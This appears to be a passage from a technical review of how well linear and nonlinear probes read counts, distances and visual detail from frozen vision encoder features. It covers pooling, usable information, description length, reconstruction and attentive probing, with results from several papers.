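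The two-block encoder lost pixel detail during training. After 100 epochs, or passes through the data, it was at 21.0 dB, slightly above the random-mask encoder. Over the next 200 epochs, it lost almost 3 dB while its category score rose by 3 points.

Changing the prediction target had an even larger effect on pixel detail. Xie and Alanwar kept the encoder and a four-block mask but trained the encoder to predict pixels instead of features. They also used different optimiser settings. The category probe's score fell from 64.3% to 59.8%, and the pixel probe's score rose from 18.7 to 24.6 dB.

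Category information doesn't always push out detail. I-JEPA normally takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder it is training. When Xie and Alanwar instead took the targets from a finished encoder that they never updated, random masks scored 67.3% on categories and 21.1 dB on pixels, both better than with the usual targets. Strips don't fit this trade-off either, since they scored poorly on both probes. The encoders were small, and most settings had only two training runs.

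A pixel probe measures how much of each patch's appearance a linear layer can recover from that patch's token, so it doesn't test counting or distance either. An encoder could lose fine texture while keeping an accurate count. The experiment supports the claim that the objective changes which information is linearly accessible, but not the narrower claim that better category features make the count less accessible.

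### What averaging does to a count

Even when every patch token contains useful information about layout, averaging can make that information hard to use. Let z₁ to z₁₉₆ be the final patch tokens of a ViT-B/16 and h their average. For any list of weights w,

w · h = (w · z₁ + w · z₂ + … + w · z₁₉₆) / 196

A linear probe on the pooled feature thus gets one number from each patch and averages those numbers.

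Averaging the tokens works well for categories. Suppose each token has one entry that is 1 on a dog and 0 elsewhere, and another that does the same for cats. A dog that covers 20 patches gives an average "dog" value of about 0.10, and a dog that covers 80 gives about 0.41. The "cat" value is 0 in both pictures, so "dog" gets the higher score however much of the picture the dog covers.

Now suppose an entry is 1 on any object and 0 on the background. Four objects of 10 patches each add up to 40, as do two objects of 20 patches each. Both pictures therefore have a pooled value of 40/196, or about 0.20, and no readout of that entry, however complicated, can distinguish four objects from two.

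The count becomes linear if each object patch instead carries the value 1/n, where n is the number of patches its object covers. Four objects of 10 patches each then add up to 4 × 10 × 1/10 = 4, and two objects of 20 patches each add up to 2 × 20 × 1/20 = 2. Multiplying the pooled value by 196 gives the count. Marking exactly one patch per object would also work, because the patches of every object would still add up to the same total.

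Both schemes need more than local appearance. A token can contain 1/10 only if earlier layers have identified where its object ends, even where two blocks of the same colour overlap. Self-attention can combine the necessary information, but pretraining has to produce layers that do so.

A linear classifier can choose the right one of Clevr-Count's eight possible answers if one entry of the feature vector, c, equals the count, so the task's format doesn't explain why frozen features do worse on it. The classifier can give each answer k the score kc − k²/2, which is highest when k = c. With c = 5, for example, the scores for 4, 5 and 6 are 12, 12.5 and 12.

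A probe can also do better than chance without counting the objects. Objects usually cover more of the picture when there are more of them, so a simple "object" entry in the feature vector still gives a clue to the count. This may partly explain why the supervised ResNet-50 reaches 41% on Clevr-Count with 1,000 labels.

Using the CLS token instead of averaging the patches doesn't automatically preserve counts. Attention weights add up to one, so an attention step also computes a weighted average. If it attends only to object patches and they all carry the same vector, the result is that vector, whether there are 10 patches or 40.

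Horizontal position is less demanding because the tokens need to encode their own column but not the extent of the object. Suppose the pooled feature records how many object patches lie in each column of the grid. To test whether a single shape is centred to the right of column t, a linear readout can multiply each column's total by its distance from t, with distances to the left negative, and check whether the sum is positive. A larger shape changes the size of the sum but not its sign. This fits the VAE's results, which are good on dSprites-Location and poor on Clevr-Count, but it doesn't prove that the VAE uses such a code.

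### A code for the closest object

The label in Clevr-Dist is the depth of the closest object, which is the minimum of the objects' depths. Suppose one picture has objects at depths 2 and 8 and another has two objects at depth 5. If each object adds its depth to a pooled entry, both pictures total 10, although the right answers are 2 and 5. Averaging doesn't help, because both averages are 5.

A different code solves the problem. Divide depth into eight bins, with bin 1 the nearest, and let the pooled feature contain n₁ to n₈, the number of objects in each bin. The first picture has n₂ = 1 and n₈ = 1, and the second has n₅ = 2. The total n₁ + … + n_b is at least 1 exactly when the closest object is in bin b or nearer. A linear layer can combine these totals into one score for each answer b:

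score(b) = Σⱼ (8 − max(b, j)) nⱼ − (8 − b)/2

Here max(b, j) is the larger of the two numbers. For any fixed b it is a constant, so the score is an ordinary weighted sum of the counts plus an offset. The two pictures have these scores:

| Answer b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depths 2 and 8 | 2.5 | **3** | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Depths 5 and 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | **4.5** | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

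The score rises from one answer to the next until the first occupied bin and then falls, so in both rows it is highest at the depth of the closest object. The same weights work for any number of objects.

A linear probe can therefore read the minimum from a feature that uses only eight of the 768 available entries. Those entries have to give the number of objects at each depth, so each patch must hold the reciprocal of its object's size in the entry for that object's depth. The task allows a linear answer, but pretraining may not produce such a code.

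Results from trained encoders also show that a linear probe can count objects well if the features are suitable. With all the labels, linear probes on Clevr-Count score 31% for the VAE and 62% for the supervised ResNet-50, while Assran and colleagues report 90.5% for their large MAE encoder. The networks differ in more than their pretraining, but each readout is a linear layer. The scores don't show whether MAE's tokens contain anything like one over an object's size, since other codes could give the same result. Readouts that avoid pooling require less of the encoder, because the count or the minimum doesn't have to be recoverable from an average.

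### How much is due to the images?

Among the structured tasks, only KITTI-Dist uses photographs of ordinary scenes. An encoder pretrained on photographs may produce less useful features for other kinds of image. This problem, called domain shift, could lower a probe's score for any type of label, whereas fine-tuning can adapt the encoder to the new images.

Domain shift can't explain everything, because the ranking of encoders changes between tasks on the same images. On Clevr scenes, the VAE beats the supervised encoder at predicting distance but loses to it at counting. On dSprites shapes, it wins at location but loses at orientation. A general weakness on rendered images would affect both tasks on each dataset.

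Unfamiliar images don't always produce a large gap between linear probing and fine-tuning. In EuroSAT, the model sorts small satellite images into ten types of land use, such as river, highway or residential area. With all the labels, the supervised encoder scores 96.5% with a linear probe and 98.8% after fine-tuning. On Resisc45, which has aerial images of 45 kinds of scene, the scores are 88.6% and 95.3%. These images look quite unlike most of ImageNet, but the tasks are still about categories. The results are weaker evidence about dSprites, because its white shapes on a black background lack the natural colours and textures of satellite images.

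SVHN is the opposite case, because its images are photographs, yet the gap is 27 points even with all the labels. But the images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and Zhai and colleagues enlarged them to 224 by 224, so they too may have been unlike the images used to pretrain the encoder.

KITTI-Dist is the best evidence that domain matters. Its gap is only 6 to 8 points, compared with 37 points on Clevr-Dist with all the labels. The effect of pretraining labels also largely reverses. With 1,000 labels per task, the six encoders trained to predict ImageNet labels score 56.8% to 70.3% on KITTI-Dist, while the ten trained without labels score 31.6% to 62.8%. On Clevr-Dist, every encoder trained without labels beat every encoder trained with them.

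But KITTI-Dist changes the task as well as the images. The model must always judge the distance to a vehicle, so features that recognize cars and vans help. Label-trained encoders may do well there because they find the vehicle more reliably, rather than because they represent distance better in photographs than in rendered scenes.

Depth estimation on indoor photographs gives another reversal with the same kind of problem. When Moutakanni and colleagues compared encoders on NYU-Depth v2, their version of DINOv2 trained with only unresized crops had an error of 0.411, against 0.482 for MAE and 0.537 for I-JEPA. On Clevr-Dist, MAE and I-JEPA had been well ahead of DINO, which also matches crops. More pretraining data doesn't explain the whole difference, because an I-JEPA encoder trained on the same larger dataset still had an error of 0.521. But depth estimation requires distances throughout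 the picture, so the readout doesn't have to find the smallest one. The crop-only encoder was also trained without the resizing that makes apparent size a poor guide to distance.

Moutakanni and colleagues tested new domains and new tasks separately, but only for recognition, not counting. On satellite and medical images, replacing the full set of augmentations with plain crops changed scores by −0.3 to +2.5 points. For new tasks such as recognizing logos, traffic signs and products, they also tried crops with resizing but no colour changes, which lowered accuracy on traffic signs by 4 points and raised it slightly on logos.

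A cleaner experiment would use the same rendered scenes for two tasks, such as naming an object's shape and counting the objects, and repeat both tasks with photographs. The encoder, the number of labels and the tuning would stay the same. If domain shift were the main cause, the probe would do badly on both rendered tasks and well on both photographic ones. If the type of label mattered more, the probe would do well at naming shapes and badly at counting in both kinds of image.

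## Is the count missing from the frozen features, or only hard to read?

Even when trained on all 70,000 labels, a linear probe on the supervised ResNet-50 miscounts the objects in 38% of Clevr pictures. Either the features lack some information about the count, or they hold it in a form that a linear layer can't use. Information theory can express this difference exactly, but its best-known measure helps little in comparing encoders.

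### Why Shannon information can't rank encoders

The entropy H(Y) of a label Y is, roughly, the average number of bits needed to specify the label. Clevr-Count has eight possible answers, so if they are equally common, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The mutual information I(Y; X) is how much seeing the image X reduces the entropy of Y. People can count the objects in nearly every Clevr picture, so I(Y; X) is close to 3 bits.

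An encoder computes its features h(X) from the image alone. According to the data-processing inequality, such a computation can lose information about the label but can't add any:

I(Y; h(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

The two sides are equal if the encoder gives every image a different feature vector, because one could then, in principle, work out which image a vector came from and count the objects in it. The features of such an encoder contain all the information about the count that the image does, even if a probe predicts the count poorly.

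In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) make this argument about BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. Two different sentences almost never produce the same vectors, so BERT's output contains as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The same is true of any other encoder that keeps its inputs distinct, so mutual information can't rank these encoders. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) add that by this measure the raw data are always at least as good as any features computed from them.

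The argument ignores rounding, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge. A 224-by-224 colour picture takes up 1.2 million bits. In 32-bit numbers, the patch tokens of a ViT-B/16 take up 4.8 million bits but the pooled feature only 24,576, so the pooled feature can't be different for every possible picture. It can easily be different for every picture in a dataset, since 17 bits are enough to number 70,000 pictures. But two pictures with different counts might then differ only in the last decimal places of their features, which a realistic readout couldn't use.

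Pimentel and colleagues trained deep networks to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, once from BERT's vectors and once from fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. BERT's vectors also identify the word, so they must contain at least as much information about its part of speech. Yet the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five languages. They attribute this to the finite training data and recommend that future work concentrate on how easily a probe can extract information.

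### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the readout into account. One first chooses a family V of permitted readouts, such as all linear layers followed by a softmax. Let H_V(Y | h(X)) be the lowest average loss, in bits, that any readout in V can achieve when it sees the features, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can achieve without them. The usable information is the difference:

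I_V(h(X) → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h(X))

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear readouts, the loss of a well-trained linear probe estimates the second term. For linear regression with squared error, usable information is the label's variance times the share of it that the probe explains (R²).

Usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, so computation can create it. In an example from Xu and colleagues, someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt a message, so the encrypted and plain texts have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about. But for a reader with limited computing power, decryption makes almost all of that information usable. An encoder's layers can similarly make the number of objects in a picture more usable, but they can also fail to. *Bridging Functional and Representational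 Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding of a label can have high total information but low usable information.

A small example shows how much the two quantities can differ. Let a and b be two features, each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. The label y is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 (XOR). Together, a and b determine y, so their mutual information with y is 1 bit. A linear readout computes a score s from the features and predicts y = 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The last two columns give s for a readout that uses only a and b, and for one that also uses their product ab.

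| a | b | y | Score from a and b: w₁a + w₂b + c | Score with ab added: k(2a + 2b − 4ab − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c | −k |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + c | k |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + c | k |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c | −k |

With a and b alone, the scores of the two rows where y = 0 add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do those of the two rows where y = 1. No choice of weights can give the y = 1 rows a higher average score than the y = 0 rows. The loss is a convex function of the score, so spreading the two scores in either pair around their average can't reduce that pair's combined loss. The readout therefore minimizes its loss by scoring every row 0, which gives a probability of one half and a loss of 1 bit. It would have the same loss without the features, so the usable information is 0 bits.

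With the product added, every score has the correct sign, and the loss is log₂(1 + e⁻ᵏ). At k = 5 the loss is about 0.01 bits, so the usable information is 0.99 bits, and the usable information approaches 1 bit as k grows. The mutual information is 1 bit with or without the product, because ab is computed from a and b. A small nonlinear network could compute the product from a and b, so the information was usable to such networks before the product was added.

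### Counting the cost of learning

Usable information depends on the best readout in the family, regardless of how many labels it takes to find it. Two other measures also take into account the number of labels needed.

The first is description length. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the features but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. In their online code, she sends the first few labels uncompressed, using log₂ K bits each for K possible answers. Both then train the same readout on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label that the readout gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. After each block they retrain on all the labels sent so far, until Bob has them all. The total number of bits is small if the readout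 learns an accurate rule from few examples. In a second version, the variational code, Alice also sends the readout's weights, so a readout that needs many precise weights takes more bits.

Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo, another language model. They trained one probe to predict real parts of speech and another to predict tags assigned to words at random. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), because the probe could memorise a tag for each word. But the variational code was longer for the random tags (267 kilobits) than for the real ones (163). On the next layer, accuracy was 91.9% for the random tags and 97.5% for the real ones, with code lengths of 470 and 85 kilobits respectively.

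For Clevr-Count, sending 70,000 labels without any features would take 210,000 bits. VTAB's accuracies aren't enough to calculate how much the ResNet-50's features would reduce this, but they do limit the reduction. Whenever a readout's top answer is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of at most one half, so sending it takes at least 1 bit. At an error rate of 38%, every further 10,000 labels would take at least 3,800 bits, and probably far more. If extra training didn't help the probe, the number of bits per label would never fall. If a linear layer could count reliably from the features, further labels would soon take almost no bits.

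Whitney and colleagues plot a readout's loss against its number of training labels. On this loss-data curve, the usual probe score corresponds to the height at one point, and description length is the area under the curve up to that point. Mutual information corresponds to the height that a fully flexible readout would reach with unlimited data.

They point out that the ranking of two encoders can depend on how many labeled examples are used for training. Suppose the label is the parity of a hidden subset of 100 bits, or whether that subset contains an odd number of ones. XOR is the same problem with two bits. One representation is the correct label with a 10% chance of being flipped, which gives 90% accuracy immediately but never more. The other is the 100 raw bits, which are nearly useless until the learner has about 100 examples. After that, the learner can solve for the hidden subset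 and make no more errors. In a milder case, the VAE's lead over the supervised encoder on Clevr-Dist nearly disappears with more labels.

Whitney and colleagues therefore fix the loss instead of the number of labels. For a tolerance ε chosen by the user, the ε sample complexity is the number of labels needed to bring the loss below ε, and the surplus description length is the area between the loss curve and ε. If the tolerance for Clevr-Count is 0.3 bits per label, the linear readout of the ResNet-50 doesn't reach it even with 70,000 labels, because an error rate of 38% means a loss of at least 0.38 bits. Its sample complexity is more than 70,000 and may be infinite, in which case the surplus grows without limit. The curve for a linear readout can't show whether the count is absent or only a nonlinear readout could extract it.

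### Rebuilding pictures from patch tokens

Researchers can look for the count without training a readout on count labels. They freeze the encoder and train a decoder to rebuild the image from the encoder's features. If the decoder reliably restores the right number of blocks in new pictures, the features must contain the count in some form.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, were the first to invert the features of modern convolutional networks. They found that several layers keep "photographically accurate information" about the image. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct images from the features of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Their network could recover the colours and rough positions of large objects even from AlexNet's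 final output of 1,000 class scores.

Their work also shows that a decoder can reconstruct details that are missing from the features. When they computed simple features from black-and-white versions of photographs, the decoder still coloured grass and sky correctly most of the time. The features had no colour information, so the decoder must have learned the usual colours. A decoder could similarly add a plausible number of windows to a house.

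Decoders for current encoders are much better. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer to rebuild ImageNet pictures from the patch tokens of frozen encoders, including the image-text encoder SigLIP2. They compared the results with SD-VAE, a widely used autoencoder built for image generation. Reconstruction FID (rFID) measures how much the reconstructions as a group differ statistically from the originals, and lower is better.

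| Encoder | rFID | Linear probe on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, base size | 0.16 | 68.0 |
| DINOv2, base size | 0.49 | 84.5 |
| SigLIP2, base size | 0.53 | 79.1 |
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0 |

SD-VAE is a clear case of information that is present but not linearly accessible. Its decoder can redraw a recognizable dog from its code, yet a linear probe on the same code identifies the category only 8% of the time. The comparison with the frozen encoders is uneven, because SD-VAE compresses a picture to 4,096 numbers, while their patch tokens contain 196,608.

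These scores are weaker evidence about counts. A reconstruction with four blocks instead of five would hardly change the statistics of the whole group. Zheng and colleagues also trained the decoder partly to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, which rewards plausible detail whether or not it is correct.

A stricter measure compares each reconstruction with its original pixel by pixel. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, report 18.9 decibels for the standard method, which uses only the encoder's last layer. That corresponds to a typical error of about 11% of the full brightness range. When they summed the outputs of the last 23 of DINOv3's 24 layers, they got 27.0 decibels, or an error of about 4.5%. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, from 85.4% to 85.2%, so it gives almost no indication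 of how much visual detail the features contain.

The decoder also limits these results. Training it on more data raised the score from 27.0 to 29.1 decibels, although the features were the same. A reconstruction therefore gives only a lower bound on what the features contain, and a blurry one doesn't prove that the features lack the missing detail.

Much of the detail comes from early layers, which a standard probe doesn't use. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, used the same sum of DINOv3 layers and found that the five shallowest contributed most to the reconstruction. The high scores are therefore better evidence about the network as a whole than about its final output.

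Pretraining also affects how much detail reaches the last layer. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compared SigLIP, which learns only to match images with captions, with SigLIP2, which also learns to write captions and predict hidden parts of images. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were better at all four image sizes. The paper measured quality by the similarity of CLIP or SigLIP2 features, so a missing object could easily go undetected.

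*UniSpace* (2026) tested whether SigLIP2's frozen layers can pass on fine detail. It replaced the map that turns pixels into patch tokens with a randomly initialised one and left all the later layers unchanged. Reconstruction from the last layer improved from 21.0 to 24.7 decibels. The layers can evidently transmit more detail than they do with the pretrained map, but this doesn't mean that the original features contain that detail.

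Singh and colleagues trained a model to predict the next frames of a video from a moving robot. When the model used last-layer features, the number of windows on a building could change from one frame to the next. The scene was more stable when it used features from several layers. This suggests that last-layer features preserve such details less reliably, although the prediction model may have caused the errors.

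The images in *ResVision* (2026) contained rows of small patterns, sometimes several within the area of a single token. A linear classifier on ten of the vision encoder's tokens recovered the count with 100% accuracy, even when the language model attached to the encoder reported it incorrectly. The count was therefore linearly accessible in the tokens, though these images are far simpler than a Clevr scene.

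### What a single pooled vector keeps

Averaging the patch tokens may remove a count they contain, as in the earlier example where four small objects and two large ones had the same average. Real tokens vary from patch to patch, so the averages are unlikely to match exactly, but the difference could be very small.

Early inversion experiments found a large loss where a grid of features becomes a single vector. Dosovitskiy and Brox found about twice as much error when reconstructing images from AlexNet's first vector layer as from the last grid before it. In *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), successive grids preserved the image's details, though less and less sharply. Reconstructions from the 4,096-number vectors contained parts similar to the original's but arranged differently. AlexNet computes its vector with learned weights instead of an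 average, so the loss may differ in size for pooled features.

In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) examined pooled features with a diffusion model, which generates images starting from random noise. They gave it the 2,048-number vector that a ResNet-50 produced for one picture and generated many images from it. The vector probably encodes what all the images share and omits what varies among them.

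Researchers found that self-supervised features kept the size of objects and the colours of the background, even though training on altered views should discourage this. Most of the invariance was in the projector, a small extra network usually removed after pretraining. Training with resized crops may therefore remove less information about distance from the features than the training objective suggests.

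To test for the count, one would generate many images from the vector of a five-block picture and check whether they all contain five blocks. If they did, the vector would almost certainly contain the count, but a varying number would be less clear evidence. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* uses the same method on averaged patch tokens and treats any quality that varies as absent from the features. That conclusion is too strong, because the generator may not use everything the features contain. The generator built by Bordes and colleagues first reduces the vector from 2,048 numbers to 512, and could lose the count at that step.

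Probe accuracy itself sets a lower limit on what a pooled vector contains. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a readout with error rate e on K equally common answers implies that

I(Y; h(X)) ≥ log₂ K − H₂(e) − e log₂(K − 1)

where H₂(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). For the ResNet-50 on Clevr-Count, e is 0.383 and K is 8, so the pooled feature contains at least 0.96 of the 3 bits. For the large MAE encoder, whose linear probe scored 90.5%, the limit is 2.28 bits. The other 2 bits in the ResNet-50's case may be gone, or they may be there in a form that a linear layer can't use. A more accurate nonlinear readout of the same vector would raise the limit.

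## How much of the gap do richer readouts of frozen features close?

A standard linear probe takes one pooled vector from the encoder's last layer as input. It can't use the earlier layers or the separate patch tokens, and it can't multiply one feature by another. Several groups have lifted these limits while keeping the encoder frozen. With 1,000 labels per task, the best of their readouts beat full fine-tuning on average on the structured tasks, although the fine-tuned networks had received little tuning.

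### Adding earlier layers

Fine-tuning changes millions of weights, yet it works with only 1,000 labels. Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022), in *Head2Toe*, suspected that it mostly brings out features that earlier layers already compute. Let hᵢ be the activation of neuron i, zⱼ the total input to neuron j, and Δwᵢⱼ the amount by which fine-tuning changes the weight between them. If all the changes are small, the network's output F becomes approximately

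F(x; w + Δw) ≈ F(x; w) + Σᵢ cᵢ hᵢ,  with cᵢ = Σⱼ (∂F/∂zⱼ) Δwᵢⱼ

The added term is a weighted sum of activations from the whole network, as is the output of a linear readout of all layers. The readout's weights are fixed, but the added term's weights, cᵢ, contain a derivative that changes from image to image. The two are equivalent only if that change is small.

A ResNet-50 can supply 1.7 million such activations, far too many to fit with 1,000 labels, so Head2Toe selects some of them for each task. It first averages each layer's output over blocks of neighbouring positions, scales the layers to the same length and joins them into one long vector. It then trains a linear layer with a group-lasso penalty, which is proportional to the sum of these scores:

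sᵢ = √( Σₖ wᵢₖ² )

Here wᵢₖ is the weight from feature i to answer k. The penalty groups all of a feature's weights, so it pushes them towards zero together. Head2Toe keeps the highest-scoring features, often a few thousand, and trains a new linear layer on them without the penalty.

The table gives unweighted averages of the scores that Evci and colleagues report for two encoders pretrained on ImageNet labels.

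| Accuracy (%), 1,000 labels | Linear probe | Head2Toe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, natural (7 tasks) | 65.2 | 70.5 | 63.0 |
| ResNet-50, specialized (4) | 80.6 | 81.6 | 80.3 |
| ResNet-50, structured (8) | 38.1 | 53.7 | 55.9 |
| ViT-B/16, natural | 59.7 | 71.3 | 65.2 |
| ViT-B/16, specialized | 78.0 | 82.6 | 81.7 |
| ViT-B/16, structured | 34.2 | 46.6 | 52.2 |

On the structured tasks, Head2Toe closes nearly 90% of the gap for the ResNet-50 and about 70% for the ViT-B/16. The rest of the ResNet-50's gap comes entirely from dSprites-Location, where Head2Toe scores 64.9% and fine-tuning scores 94.8%. Head2Toe beats fine-tuning by almost 2 points on the other seven tasks. Its gain on the natural group comes almost entirely from reading house numbers (SVHN), where accuracy rises from 47.5% to 84.1%. The average for the group's other six tasks, which involve recognizing categories,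 stays at about 68%.

With a ViT-B/16, Head2Toe closes more of the gap to fine-tuning on distance estimation than on counting. It raises accuracy on Clevr-Dist from 36.2% to 58.4%, close to fine-tuning's 60.5%, but on Clevr-Count only from 38.5% to 49.3%, compared with 71.5% for fine-tuning.

Selecting features also matters. A ResNet-50 readout that used all the features, with an ordinary penalty on large weights, averaged 49.0% on the structured tasks, almost 5 points below Head2Toe.

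These comparisons favour Head2Toe, because it was tuned over 24 combinations of settings and fine-tuning over only four. In a more extensive search by Zhai and colleagues, a fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached 64.6% on the structured tasks. Measured against that score, Head2Toe closes only about 60% of the gap. Some of its gain may also come from spatial information rather than depth, because averaging over blocks of positions keeps a coarse grid of the image, which the usual pooled feature loses.

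### Adding a nonlinear readout

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Structured Model Probing*, separated the effect of using more layers from that of using a more flexible readout. Like Jia and colleagues, they used a ViT-B/16 with supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k. They took features from three points in every layer. At each point they averaged over the patches to get the usual pooled vector, and separately averaged the entries of each token to get one number per patch, which together form a rough map of the image. They then trained either a linear layer or a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small nonlinear network, on all these features together.

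| Accuracy (%), 1,000 labels | Linear, last layer | Linear, all layers | MLP, all layers | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six category tasks | 78.9 | 76.7 | 73.1 | 74.0 |
| SVHN | 35.7 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 87.4 |
| Eight structured tasks | 28.6 | 45.3 | 54.7 | 47.6 |
| – Clevr-Count | 31.0 | 48.2 | 77.2 | 56.3 |
| – Clevr-Dist | 29.9 | 52.5 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| – dSprites-Location | 11.7 | 48.7 | 72.3 | 57.5 |

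The extra layers add about 17 points on the structured tasks, and the nonlinear readout, an MLP, adds another 9. Most of Clevr-Count's improvement comes from the nonlinear readout, which raises accuracy by 29 points without any change to the features. Much of the information about the count was therefore available in a form that a linear layer couldn't use. On Clevr-Dist, most of the improvement comes from the extra layers, and the nonlinear readout adds only 5 points.

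On the six category tasks, each addition lowers accuracy. The last layer already encodes categories in a form that is easy to read out, and a larger readout mainly adds weights that can overfit the 1,000 labels.

Wu and colleagues therefore combined a linear layer with an MLP and penalised the MLP's weights when they grew too large relative to the linear layer's. The readout stays almost linear when a few features are enough and becomes more nonlinear when a task needs many. It averages 55.4% on the structured tasks and 80.7% on the natural ones. For scene recognition (Sun397), it relies mostly on deep layers, while for Clevr-Dist it spreads its weights over the whole network.

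The fine-tuned scores in the table come from Jia and colleagues, and fine-tuning can do better. Using a heavier search, Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned two encoders to above 96% on Clevr-Count with 1,000 labels. The MLP's 77.2% is far above the linear probe but well below 96%.

Combining layers can also help with photographs when the readout has more labels. In *Vertical Fusion*, Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026) joined the CLS tokens from all 12 layers of a frozen DINOv2 encoder and used an MLP to compress them to 256 numbers. Accuracy averaged 91.4% over 16 classification datasets, compared with 89.5% for the best single layer. The largest gains, about 7 points, were on traffic signs and aircraft models.

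They also trained a separate MLP on each layer and found that, depending on the dataset, at least one earlier layer was right on 18% to 76% of the images that the last layer got wrong. The higher figures come mostly from datasets with few classes, where at least one of the eleven earlier layers can easily be right by luck. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the figure is 18%.

The single-layer baseline may be weak, too. It scores 78.1% on ImageNet, and fusing the layers raises this to 82.0%. But Zheng and colleagues report 84.5% for an ordinary linear probe on a DINOv2 encoder of the same size. The single-layer MLPs pass their features through only 128 hidden units, which is probably too few for 1,000 classes.

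### Letting the readout choose among patch tokens

An attentive probe replaces the fixed average of the patch tokens with a learned one. If the last layer's tokens are z₁ to z_N, the readout learns a vector u, called a query, and gives each token a weight:

aᵢ = exp(u · zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(u · zₖ)

y = V (a₁z₁ + … + a_N z_N)

V is a learned matrix, and a linear layer classifies y. The weights are positive and add up to one. If u is zero, the weights are equal and the readout averages the tokens uniformly. Otherwise, it gives more weight to tokens that match the query. The readout is nonlinear because the weights depend on the tokens.

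*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares many versions of this idea and proposes a small one with several queries, each computing its own part of y. With 32 queries on a ViT-B/16, the queries have 24,576 parameters, V has 589,824 and the ImageNet classifier has 769,000. The total of 1.38 million is less than twice that of a linear probe. The table shows ImageNet accuracy, with trained parameters in millions in parentheses.

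| Encoder | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-S/16 | 47.4 (0.4) | 64.6 (0.5) | 80.6 (22) |
| MAE, ViT-B/16 | 67.7 (0.8) | 75.6 (1.4) | 83.6 (87) |
| MAE, ViT-L/16 | 76.0 (1.0) | 79.3 (2.1) | 85.9 (304) |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 77.3 (0.8) | 77.8 (1.4) | 82.8 (87) |

An attention readout closes half the gap between linear probing and fine-tuning for the MAE ViT-B/16, but less than a tenth of it for DINO. DINO's training already produces a useful summary of the image in the CLS token, whereas MAE's leaves the information spread over the patches. The gain is also small for newer encoders with a good summary token, such as the large DINOv3 model, where accuracy rises from 86.6% to 87.1%.

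The evaluation covers only classification, but the formula suggests what attention could do for distance and counting. Suppose every object patch encodes the depth d of its object and gets a score of −2d, while background patches get negligible weight. If a picture has two equally large objects at depths 2 and 8, the nearer one gets almost all the weight, and the weighted average depth is 2.00004. If both objects are at depth 5, the average is 5. The attentive probe can therefore recover the closest object's depth from tokens that encode only depth, whereas a linear probe on the plain average would need tokens that encode depth in a much more elaborate way.

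Attention doesn't help counting in the same way, because it still computes a weighted average of the tokens. As with plain averaging, the readout can count objects only if the tokens contain something that depends on where each object ends.

Larger readouts of patch tokens can recover a good deal of depth information. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained an encoder, ViT-22B, to predict categories for about 4 billion images. They then froze it and trained two readouts of only its last layer to estimate depth throughout street scenes. A linear readout put 77.9% of its estimates within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. A Dense Prediction Transformer, a much larger decoder, reached 90.9%. The same decoder reached 87.1% on a far smaller encoder, ViT-L, so the choice of readout mattered more than the size of the encoder. They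 conclude that the features retain enough geometry but that "only some of it is available for a trivial readout". They don't report a fine-tuned score for this task, so we can't tell how much of the gap the decoder closes.

### Questions about scenes with several objects

Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, used an even larger readout to answer questions such as how many small green objects have the same material as the purple cube. They trained a transformer with 2, 5 or 15 layers to take the frozen patch tokens and the words of the question and choose the answer. Most of the scenes were synthetic, including versions of Clevr and dSprites with several objects.

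The 15-layer readouts of DINOv2, MAE and CLIP were among the best on all three synthetic datasets. MAE's strong result again suggests that its low scores under small linear probes come partly from the form of its features. Questions about number were generally the hardest for almost every encoder.

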